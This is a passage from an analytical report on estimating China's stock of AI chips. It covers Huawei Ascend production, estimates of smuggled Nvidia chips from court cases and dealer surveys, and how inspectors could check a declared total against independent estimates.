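These companies compete with Huawei for memory. TrendForce reports that Cambricon and T-Head are testing CXMT's newest HBM. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026. If each had 80 gigabytes of memory, like a Siyuan 590, they would need 40 million gigabytes, almost as much as Huawei's entire remaining stockpile. Such a target is weak evidence of output unless the company also has a source of memory.

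### Why the estimates for Huawei differ

The lowest prominent estimate came from the American government. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025; quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). Patel and colleagues estimate 805,000 for the same year and call the 200,000 figure significantly inaccurate.

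Epoch AI suggests that Kessler may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. A strict count of those would probably be even lower than 200,000, because CXMT had shipped very little HBM by then. He might instead have meant chips with Chinese logic dies, wherever their memory came from. With the yields used above, 200,000 910Cs would need only about 1,700 wafers a month, less than 4% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis attributes to SMIC. For Kessler's number to be right, either yields must have been much lower or SMIC must have been giving most of its capacity to other products. Both sides had an interest in their estimates, since Kessler was defending the effect of existing controls and Patel and colleagues were arguing for stricter ones on memory.

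Private analysts' estimates of total computing power differ more because of the mix of models than because of the number of chips. The research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000 Ascends for 2025, split evenly between the 910B and 910C, while SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Bernstein's total is 13% lower in chips but about 30% lower in H100e, because a 910C has more than twice the computing power of a 910B.

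Die counts are also easy to mistake for chip counts. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascends. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 chips, although the die count is close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips.

Forecasts for 2026 also differ because Huawei changed its design. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026. In Epoch AI's model, half of the chips avoid that limit by using slower memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026 as a deliberately aggressive case. Epoch AI's later central estimate for 2025 is also 800,000.

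Feith (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, like the similar B200, this is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's figure would be 500,000, so disagreement about that chip could explain most of the gap but not all of it.

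### What factory records could show

Inspectors could replace many of these assumptions with records. They could also run the calculation backwards, as Epoch AI already does for the global industry. Epoch AI estimates the wafers, packaging and memory needed to make the chips sold, allowing for delays and unsold stock, and compares the result with supply.

Suppose that Huawei declares 600,000 910Cs from one year. With the yields used above, it would have assembled 750,000 packages from 1.5 million working dies and 6 million memory stacks, and the dies would have required 62,500 wafers. If the foundry's records show 100,000 wafers, there are two main explanations. Either the yield was 19% instead of 30%, or Huawei has another 900,000 working dies, enough for 360,000 chips. Inspectors would need several kinds of records to tell which is true:

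- Wafer starts and tool logs at the foundry. Each die design needs its own set of masks, the patterned plates through which a machine projects the circuit onto the wafer. The machine's log should show which masks it used and on how many wafers.
- Test and scrap records. A foundry tests each die before cutting the wafer and records which ones work. Inspectors could retest a random sample of rejected dies and watch the factory destroy the rest. Otherwise, a factory could hide good dies by calling them defective. On 100,000 wafers, reporting a yield of 20% instead of 30% would hide 800,000 dies.
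- Stacking records at memory makers. Most of CXMT's wafers become ordinary memory, so its total output says little. HBM needs extra steps, including etching vertical connections through the silicon and stacking the dies, and inspectors could count at those steps.
- Parts received, failed packages and finished chips at packaging plants. Logic and memory come together here, which probably makes this the best single place to count. The plant's shipments should match the serial numbers in the declaration.

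The 950PR makes the memory check much weaker. If its memory is similar to phone memory, Huawei can draw on a supply far too large to limit the number of chips it can make. Inspectors would then have to rely on the logic dies and the packaging plants.

The best records of the foreign parts are outside China. TSMC should know how many Ascend wafers it made, and Samsung should know how many HBM stacks it shipped and to whom. Inspectors could then open a random sample of broken Ascends to see who made the dies inside. If 60% of the 2 million dies in finished chips came from TSMC, for example, those chips would contain about 1.2 million of TSMC's 2.9 million dies. Huawei would have to account for the other 1.7 million as packaging failures, scrap or unused stock.

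All of these checks require inspectors to know where the factories are. Huawei is adding two factories, and Tom's Hardware reports that their ownership is unclear. The companies that sold and serviced the foreign machines could provide a further check, because their records should show where they installed each one. A foundry could also alter its old logs before inspectors arrive, though it would have to make them agree with the records of its packaging plants, memory suppliers and customers.

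## Estimating the number of smuggled chips

Nobody outside the smuggling trade has a record of smuggled chips, so estimators start from the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and make an assumption about how much went undetected. The most detailed public attempt is Epoch AI's study of April 2026. Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled by the end of 2025 (90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million). This corresponds to about 466,000 chips, because many of the smuggled chips are faster than an H100.

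A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain, usually outside China, and then reach a buyer inside China. Epoch AI calls these steps diversion and resale, and estimates the total number of smuggled chips separately from each. Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer picks a random value for every uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals gives the uncertainty interval for each estimate.

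### Scaling up the known cases

The diversion model begins with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. Together they come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for roughly 252,000 H100e. The other ten range from six chips linked to a college student to 10,000 chips in a case involving the company Aperia.

The model then corrects this total in two directions. Some allegations are false or overstated, and some of the chips never reached China, so the total has to come down. But investigators miss many cases, so it also has to go up:

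smuggled H100e = alleged H100e × share that really arrived ÷ share detected

Epoch AI's estimate of the detection rate has a median of about 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that seem to be missing from Megaspeed. It then subtracts about another 20% for general errors in the reports. Using the middle of each range leaves about 153,000 of the 282,000 H100e. The table applies three detection rates to both figures.

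| Detection rate | Without discounts (282,000 H100e) | With discounts (153,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The full diversion model gives a median of 530,000 H100e and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the figures in the last column. So the discounts explain most of the difference between the simple calculation and the published result. The rest probably comes from the simulation, since the median of a product of uncertain numbers usually differs a little from the product of their midpoints.

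The detection rate matters more than any other input, and Epoch AI guessed it by analogy with tax evasion, of which authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, of which they detect about 33%. It expects authorities to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. The study is slightly inconsistent, as one of its notes puts the top of the range at 60%, which would make the lowest figure in the last column about 255,000.

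A single detection rate for every case may also be wrong. A company that moves billions of dollars of servers leaves more traces than a trader with a few boxes, so investigators may catch most of the large schemes and few of the small ones. If they have found every scheme as large as the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases but only 25% of the trade in smaller lots, the total would be about 225,000 H100e using the same discounts, which is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

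A later arrest suggests that this is too optimistic about the investigators. According to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, the US Department of Justice announced on 1 October 2026 the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, for allegedly sending servers worth more than $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024. Those servers would contain roughly 10,000 chips, as many as in the third-largest case on Epoch AI's list. Unless some of them are already on the list under another name, a fairly large scheme had stayed out of public view for about two years.

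### What the main cases show about quantity

Press reports often give the value of everything a suspected smuggler bought, which can be several times what reached China.

| Case | Bought, imported or attempted | Alleged or believed to have reached China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers | $510 million specifically, "most" of the rest in general terms | Charged, one guilty plea |
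| Megaspeed | 136,000 chips | Unknown, with about 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Reported, under investigation |
| Earthmade | More than $300 million of servers | More than $300 million | Charged |
| Hao Global | $160.8 million of chips | About $50 million, or 1,776 chips | Proved by guilty plea |
| Taiwan, 2026 | 130 servers | 74 servers | Charged |
| C4ADS's records | 50 shipments, plus at least 56 chips bought by universities and research institutes | About $15 million in all | Inferred from trade and purchase records |

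In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, a sales manager, and a contractor with conspiring to unlawfully divert US AI technology (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, $2.5 billion of servers went to a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the court papers, and brokers then forwarded servers to China. Prosecutors give a specific value for the servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million of servers arrived.

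Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips and 141,000 H100e. At the same rate, $510 million is about 16,000 chips and 29,000 H100e. Even this may be too many, because an official quoted by the US Department of Justice spoke of "hundreds of servers", and 16,000 chips would fill 2,000 ordinary eight-chip servers. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the conversion may count some of the money paid for the rest of the server as spending on chips.

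There is also evidence that far more than $510 million of servers reached China. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used everything it bought, and that most of its orders went to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the company as Bangkok-based OBON and reports that officials believe it lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its purchases would have needed. Epoch AI's assumption that at least half of the servers reached China is reasonable on this evidence, although no court has tested the evidence.

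The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported that the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges in October 2026. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not by itself establish how many chips arrived. Prosecutors also accuse him of helping to stage dummy servers for an inspection. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and was due to go on trial on 2 November, and that the sales manager is still a fugitive. Alibaba, the alleged recipient, denies receiving the chips.

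A press investigation quoted by Epoch AI reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. It also reported that Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 chips would amount to about 111,000 H100e, because most of them seem to be Blackwells.

A missing chip may not be in China. Megaspeed could have had chips in storage, in transit or at a site that nobody inspected, and any it imported after an inspection would also look missing. If the missing chips are still in Malaysia and Chinese companies rent them, they belong in the estimate of remote access, and including them in the smuggling estimate would count them twice. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that the company had found no proof that Megaspeed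 smuggled chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked, and that the Justice Department is investigating.

Megaspeed could have diverted more than 50,000 chips, because chips can still be moved after they are catalogued. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes such a route to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Dealers reportedly waited until Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested Blackwell servers at sites in Southeast Asia, then took the servers apart and sent them to China. The article relies on six unnamed people, and Nvidia said it had no evidence of such sites.

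The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that two Chinese firms listed Blackwell equipment as collateral or described it in loan documents for a Shanghai data centre. It also describes links between the site, Megaspeed and one of Megaspeed's former executives. The documents cover one rack of 72 chips and one server. They are good evidence that some Blackwell systems have reached China, but they give almost no indication of how many.

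Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs could be* mentions a report that the same former executive arranged the smuggling of far more chips, about 240,000 worth $7.5 billion. Megaspeed reportedly imported only 136,000 chips worth $4.6 billion, so either other companies bought many of the 240,000, the import figures are much too low, or the claim is wrong.

**Hao Global.** This case is small, but Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) uses the total in its headline, though prosecutors said they had kept about $100 million of chips from leaving the country. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* explains that Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips. Prosecutors think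 about $50 million of them reached China, so an estimate based on the headline would be about three times too high.

**Taiwan.** Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people with arranging the export of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, supposedly to Japan. They say 74 servers reached China, and GZERO Media puts their value at about $40 million. At eight chips each, those servers hold 592 chips, or about 1,500 H100e, counting each B300 as 2.5 H100e. Including all 130 servers would add another 1,100 H100e that, according to the prosecutors, did not reach China.

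Other cases ended before any chips arrived. Fortune (2026) mentions that the authorities stopped alleged attempts to smuggle 10 supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. Epoch AI rightly leaves known failures out of its list, but it still has to guess how many shipments in the remaining cases failed without anyone reporting it.

The American nonprofit C4ADS (2026) searched public documents and found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in the six months to January 2026. At the average price they paid, about $30,000 per chip, the shipments would contain about 450 chips, though some were older and probably cheaper models.

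Together, these records cover roughly 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate. C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade, because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents. The records are more useful for finding importers. Two Hong Kong companies dominated the import side, and one traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

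Two unproven cases account for almost 90% of the alleged computing power, so the diversion estimate depends heavily on what one believes about them. The next table repeats the simplified calculation with a detection rate of 25%.

| Assumption about the two largest cases | Smuggled H100e |
|---|---|
| Middle of Epoch AI's range for both | 610,000 |
| Only $510 million of the Supermicro servers arrived | 370,000 |
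| No Megaspeed chips arrived | 430,000 |
| Both of these lower assumptions | 190,000 |
| Everything alleged or missing arrived | 900,000 |

Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000 H100e, because the known cases already come close to that and investigators must have missed others. This seems too confident, since the study's own discounts reduce the known cases to about 153,000, and its final interval leaves slightly more than a 5% chance that the total is below 300,000.

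### Multiplying sellers by volume

The resale model starts inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal and dealers advertise for customers, so journalists can count some of these dealers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later and spoke to 11. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

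For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, on the multiplying scale that suits such wide ranges, are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips:

75 × 1,560 = 117,000 chips

Some buyers import chips themselves instead of going through these sellers. The study assumes that sellers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to roughly 143,000 chips.

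The estimate also depends on whether sellers' volumes vary independently or together. If volumes follow a skewed (lognormal) distribution, a few very large sellers raise the average to about 2,700 chips, although the typical seller moves 1,560. If sellers vary independently, a market of 75 will normally include some of the large ones, and the total is nearer 200,000 before the 82% correction. If all sellers' volumes rise and fall together, the median total stays at 117,000. Epoch AI chose a model in between, which combines a shock to the whole market with separate variation for each seller.

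The 2025 figures are less certain because fewer journalists counted sellers that year. The study widens its range to 20 to 200 sellers and allows for larger ones from April to July, when the American ban on the H20 was in force. The Financial Times reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold about $400 million of the more than $1 billion of chips smuggled in those months. At the average price Epoch AI uses for that report, $400 million buys about 9,600 chips in a quarter, or nearly 40,000 a year. The study uses 40,000 as its practical ceiling for one seller during the ban.

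The same uncertainty applies to every seller's claims. A dealer may exaggerate his volume to impress a customer or a journalist, and if one dealer sells a server to another who resells it, both may count it as a sale. The number of active sellers might fall while the trade grows, if a few large firms displace many small ones. The resale model's median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

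### Whether the two models confirm each other

The two models' medians, 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, look reassuringly similar given how uncertain both are. The models share some evidence, since five of the 12 diversion cases also appear among the resale cases, but the overlap matters little because those five cases amount to only about 9,000 H100e.

The overlap between Supermicro and the Financial Times' report could matter much more. The $510 million of Supermicro servers allegedly reached China in April and May 2025, at the start of the period the newspaper covered, and its report repeatedly mentioned Supermicro products. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so those servers might have sold for between $770 million and $1 billion in China. They could account for most of the billion dollars that the newspaper reported, but they probably account for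 less because the report also describes Dell and Asus servers. Nobody has published a breakdown.

The study averages the two models' results instead of adding them, so chips used in both are not counted twice. The overlap does make the models' agreement less informative. Both models also depend on what journalists and prosecutors chose to investigate, and would miss a large buyer that had its own shell companies and never advertised.

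Epoch AI's averaging method makes the final interval narrower than the evidence warrants. It pairs random results from the two models and takes a weighted average of each pair, with more weight on diversion. Very high or very low results in one model therefore tend to be averaged with ordinary results in the other, giving an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the two models were always too high or too low together, an equally weighted average would run from about 205,000 to 1.95 million. The models' errors are presumably related, but less closely than that, so an inventory should probably allow for a slightly wider range than the published one, especially at the low end.

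The averaging also explains why the final median of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate, although the diversion estimate has more weight. Both distributions have a long tail of very high totals, and including even a few of these raises the combined median.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Much of this work builds on an earlier estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch AI calculated most of these figures.

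| Period and unit | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | Uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025, chips | None | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | None | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
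| Through 2025, chips | None | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) |
| Through 2025, H100e | None | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in H100e. About half of the gap in H100e therefore comes from different assumptions about which models were smuggled. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes a roughly even split between Blackwell chips and the older H100 generation, while ChinaTalk assumes more of the older chips. This would be one of the easier questions to settle, since inspectors could learn the mix from a modest sample of smuggled servers.

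A smaller difference arises because ChinaTalk simplifies by counting each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e, on the ground that smugglers prefer the best chips. CNAS had assumed that only two thirds were H100s or H200s and the rest mostly slower A100s, which gives 103,000 H100e. With that mix, ChinaTalk's total through 2025 would be about 415,000 H100e.

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS assumptions about sellers and volumes. If CNAS overestimated the volume per seller, all three are too high. The Supermicro indictment also affects both of the later estimates. When it became public, it raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's narrow interval for 2025 is hard to justify when one case can change the median that much.

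None of these figures covers 2026, so a baseline set late in that year must also include an estimate for at least one more year of smuggling. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress assumed 276,000 chips would be smuggled in 2026, or 4% of what American chipmakers planned to produce. If these were all Blackwell chips, they would add about 690,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all earlier smuggling. But the institute chose the 4% as an input to a forecast and did not derive it from smuggling cases in 2026.

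The American licensing rule of November 2026 may reduce smuggling through Southeast Asia. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, expects smugglers to move to countries that the rule does not cover. An estimator who watched only Malaysia and Singapore would then mistake a change of route for a decline in smuggling.

### SemiAnalysis's much higher figure

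In November 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, not counting the H20 and Nvidia's other export-compliant chips. It did not specify the number of chips or the models. To estimate the number of chips, Tom's Hardware assumed the figure was the rated power of the chips alone and divided it by 700 watts for an H200 or 1,000 watts for a B200.

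A data centre needs power for processors, networking and cooling as well as for its AI chips. If SemiAnalysis meant the power of whole facilities, and a facility uses about twice as much power as its AI chips, the number of chips is about half as large.

| Meaning of 1.5 gigawatts | If all the chips were H200s | If all the chips were B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 2.1 million chips, 2.1 million H100e | 1.5 million chips, 3.8 million H100e |
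| Whole facilities | 1.1 million chips, 1.1 million H100e | 750,000 chips, 1.9 million H100e |

The same 1.5 gigawatts could therefore represent between 750,000 and 2.1 million chips. The estimates rank differently in H100e because a B200 does more arithmetic per watt than an H200. The lowest is 1.1 million H100e, which assumes H200s measured by facility power. It falls within Epoch AI's interval, even though SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of an additional year. The other three estimates are above that interval.

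The largest chip count, 2.1 million smuggled H200s, is implausible because it would equal more than half of the H100s and H200s that Huang said Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. A count based on facility power and a mix of chip models is more plausible. SemiAnalysis's figure would still be well above Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 chips, which would need roughly 0.7 to 0.9 gigawatts at the facility level.

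SemiAnalysis's figure comes from a model that tracks where accelerators go after production, so it may be more independent of the press cases than the other estimates. But if SemiAnalysis estimates smuggling by subtracting all the chips it can place elsewhere, small errors in locating those chips would cause large errors in the estimate. Huang said that 7 million H100, H200 and Blackwell chips had gone to customers outside China, and failing to locate 5% of them would add 350,000 chips to the smuggling estimate. SemiAnalysis also claimed that the Commerce Department had reached a similar conclusion, but Thomas's *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang’s Exit* notes that SemiAnalysis offered no evidence.

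Other public figures do not settle how many chips have been smuggled. American officials believe that China has smuggled more than 115,000, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Engadget, but every estimate above is consistent with that. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that about two million chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination. That exceeds the April study's upper bound of 1.1 million. The same article puts Malaysia's imports of Nvidia chips in those two years at 275,000, so most of the two million would have had to travel through other countries.

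### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has long played down the trade. Huang once claimed that its largest servers were too big to smuggle, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg in October 2026 that Huawei's progress meant Chinese buyers did not need smuggled Nvidia hardware. The price of smuggled servers in China suggests that many buyers disagree. The Blackwell rack in Shanghai, a type that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, also shows that size does not always prevent smuggling.

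At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. He blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres and cloud companies. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that he denied selling restricted chips to any customer that Nvidia believed was diverting them. Press accounts of the hearing give no figure from him for the number of smuggled chips.

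Huang's admission rules out the view that no chips are smuggled, but it is compatible with 100,000 smuggled chips or a million. Nvidia has a commercial reason to prefer a low number, and it may not know the true one. If chips disappear after the second or third resale, as Huang suggested, Nvidia's sales records will show a lawful purchase by a customer outside China. Nvidia's inspections might have provided some of the missing information, but KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported that members of two House committees who questioned Huang and Nvidia's general counsel that week came away doubting how rigorous the company's controls were. Nvidia's lack of proof against a customer is therefore weak evidence that the customer's chips stayed where they were supposed to be.

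## Comparing a declared total with an independent estimate

The three supply estimates can now go into a material balance. Subtracting the chips that have since stopped working or left the country gives an expected total, which inspectors can compare with the one China declares:

expected stock = legal imports + domestic output + smuggled chips − failures − scrapping − exports

ChinaTalk's median estimates for chips inside China are 460,000 H100e for legal imports, 904,000 for domestic output and 452,000 for smuggled chips, or about 1.82 million in all. These estimates are for roughly the end of 2025 and do not subtract losses. A declaration for the end of 2026 would need to be compared with a much higher estimate, since Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to add 880,000 H100e that year.

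### Subtracting the chips that are gone

There is little public evidence on how often AI chips fail, and nobody seems to have published failure rates for Chinese data centres. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta traced 220 interruptions to faulty chips or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. If every fault had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9% a year. Technicians can fix many of these faults, so the rate of permanent loss was probably lower. That rate could be higher for smuggled chips, which Nvidia does not service.

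Most of the computing power in ChinaTalk's tally reached its owners in 2024 and 2025, so its average age at the end of 2025 was a little over a year. By then, permanent losses would have removed about 70,000 H100e at a rate of 3% a year, 110,000 at 5%, or 200,000 at 9%. The 5% rate leaves an expected stock of 1.7 million H100e. If the register lists broken chips separately, inspectors should add back the ones that owners still hold before comparing the totals.

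If an owner writes off 1,000 chips as failed and later repairs 600 of them, it has to put those 600 back in the register. Otherwise they will be running without appearing in any record.

Resale within China does not change the number of chips in the country, but it can lower the declared total. If a cloud company sells 10,000 A100s to a dealer, it correctly removes them from its own list, and the declared total falls by 10,000 unless the dealer adds them to his. Inspectors should therefore accept a sale as a deduction only when they can find the buyer's matching entry.

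Exports are probably small for now. Restricted Nvidia chips sell for far more inside China than outside, so few owners would send them abroad. Huawei's foreign sales still need to be subtracted from the estimate, and the importing countries' customs records should show them.

Scrapping is the easiest of these terms to abuse. Suppose China declares 1.5 million H100e and says its companies have scrapped another 200,000. At Meta's fault rate, losses would be about that large, so inspectors could not reject the claim from the total alone. They could learn more from the models and ages of the scrapped chips. Even if Chinese owners had scrapped every A100 and A800 they legally bought, that would be only about 100,000 H100e. The other 100,000 would have to include H800s, H20s or Ascends, which are newer and easy to sell.

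Owners who really scrapped chips may still have the remains, a scrap dealer's invoices or warranty correspondence. Many will have kept nothing, because no rule required them to. Inspectors could accept undocumented losses up to the failure rate they observe at declared sites for chips of the same model and age, and treat any further losses as missing chips.

### Combining the three ranges

Each supply estimate has a 90% interval. Adding the three low ends gives 1.15 million H100e, and adding the three high ends gives 3.0 million, but this range is too wide because it assumes that if one estimate is far too low, the other two are as well. The three estimates rest largely on different evidence, so their errors should be mostly independent and will partly cancel.

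A standard approximation for independent errors is to square the distance from each median to the end of its interval, add the squares and take the square root. In thousands of H100e:

distance to the lower end = √(65² + 258² + 344²) ≈ 435

distance to the upper end = √(110² + 893² + 196²) ≈ 920

This gives an interval of about 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e before losses. The rule is exact only for bell curves, and the smuggling estimate is very skewed, but fitting a skewed curve to each estimate and combining the curves numerically gives almost the same interval. After losses, the expected stock is 1.7 million H100e, with an interval of about 1.3 to 2.6 million.

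Smuggling causes most of this uncertainty. The interval for smuggled chips is about 1.15 million H100e wide, or 63% of the combined median for all chips inside China. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's raises the total before losses to about 2.0 million, with an interval of 1.5 to 3.0 million.

### Testing three declarations

The table compares three possible declarations for the end of 2025 with the expected stock. The probabilities come from the combined curves and are only as reliable as ChinaTalk's intervals.

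| Declared H100e | Difference from 1.7 million | Chance that China has no more than this | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | −500,000 | About 3% | Inspection |
| 1.6 million | −100,000 | About a third | Questions about each model |
| 2.4 million | +700,000 | About 90% | A physical count to rule out overstatement |

A declaration of 1.2 million would be hard to believe, because legal imports and domestic output should come to about 1.27 million after losses, even before counting smuggled chips. The declaration could still be accurate if Chinese companies had made far fewer chips than ChinaTalk estimates, since the low end for domestic output is 560,000. Beijing could support that explanation with records from Huawei's packaging plants. If it refused, inspectors would have good reason to ask to visit those plants and the warehouses of the largest buyers.

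A declared total of 1.6 million H100e could be close to what outsiders expect and still conceal a very large stock. Suppose that smugglers brought in 1.2 million H100e, which is within ChinaTalk's interval. Beijing could reach the declared total by reporting all the legal and domestic chips (1.27 million H100e) and only 330,000 H100e of the smuggled ones. About 870,000 H100e would remain hidden, which is about 67 times the significant quantity of 13,000 calculated earlier for a training limit of 10²⁶ operations.

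Comparing each source separately makes the test stricter. If the 1.6 million consisted of 430,000 H100e of legal imports, 1.17 million of domestic chips and no smuggled chips, the total would pass. But the domestic figure would exceed ChinaTalk's upper bound, and the absence of smuggled chips would contradict the evidence from court cases. Inspectors should therefore ask for a breakdown by model even when the total looks right.

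If China declared 2.4 million H100e, 700,000 more than outsiders expected, the most likely explanation would be that the outside estimates were too low, probably because they undercounted smuggled chips. A government that wanted to hide chips would have little reason to declare more than expected. China might also be overstating its stock to get a larger growth allowance or more compensation, but a physical count would reveal that.

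### China's official capacity figure

China has already published something close to the middle declaration. The National Data Administration's *Digital China Development Report*, released in full on 8 June 2026, is the source of the widely reported figure of 1,590 exaflops (1.59 million petaflops) for the end of 2025. The agency states the figure in 16-bit operations, according to Xinhua's account of the report. The number was already public in April, in a national data survey cited by *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (刘, 2026).

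An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. Converting 1,590 exaflops into H100e means dividing by the speed of one H100, and Nvidia's specifications give several speeds:

| Type of operation | Speed of one H100 in teraflops | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit | 67 | 24 million |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1.6 million |
| 16-bit with sparsity, or 8-bit without | 1,979 | 800,000 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 400,000 |

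Sparsity is a shortcut that doubles a chip's rated speed when half of a model's numbers are zero, and chipmakers often advertise the doubled figure. Because the agency specifies 16-bit operations, the natural reading is 1.6 million. But if data centres copied the advertised speeds of their Nvidia chips into their reports, part of the capacity would count double.

The scope of the official total matters as much as its numerical precision. The previous year's report, the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), gives 280 exaflops for all of China's computing power, in 32-bit operations. For the same year, the journalist 谷 reports an estimate by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur of 725 exaflops for AI computing alone. The AI figure is larger than the total that should include it, almost certainly because the two use different precisions. Anyone who compared 280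 with 1,590 would wrongly conclude that China's capacity had grown almost sixfold in 2025.

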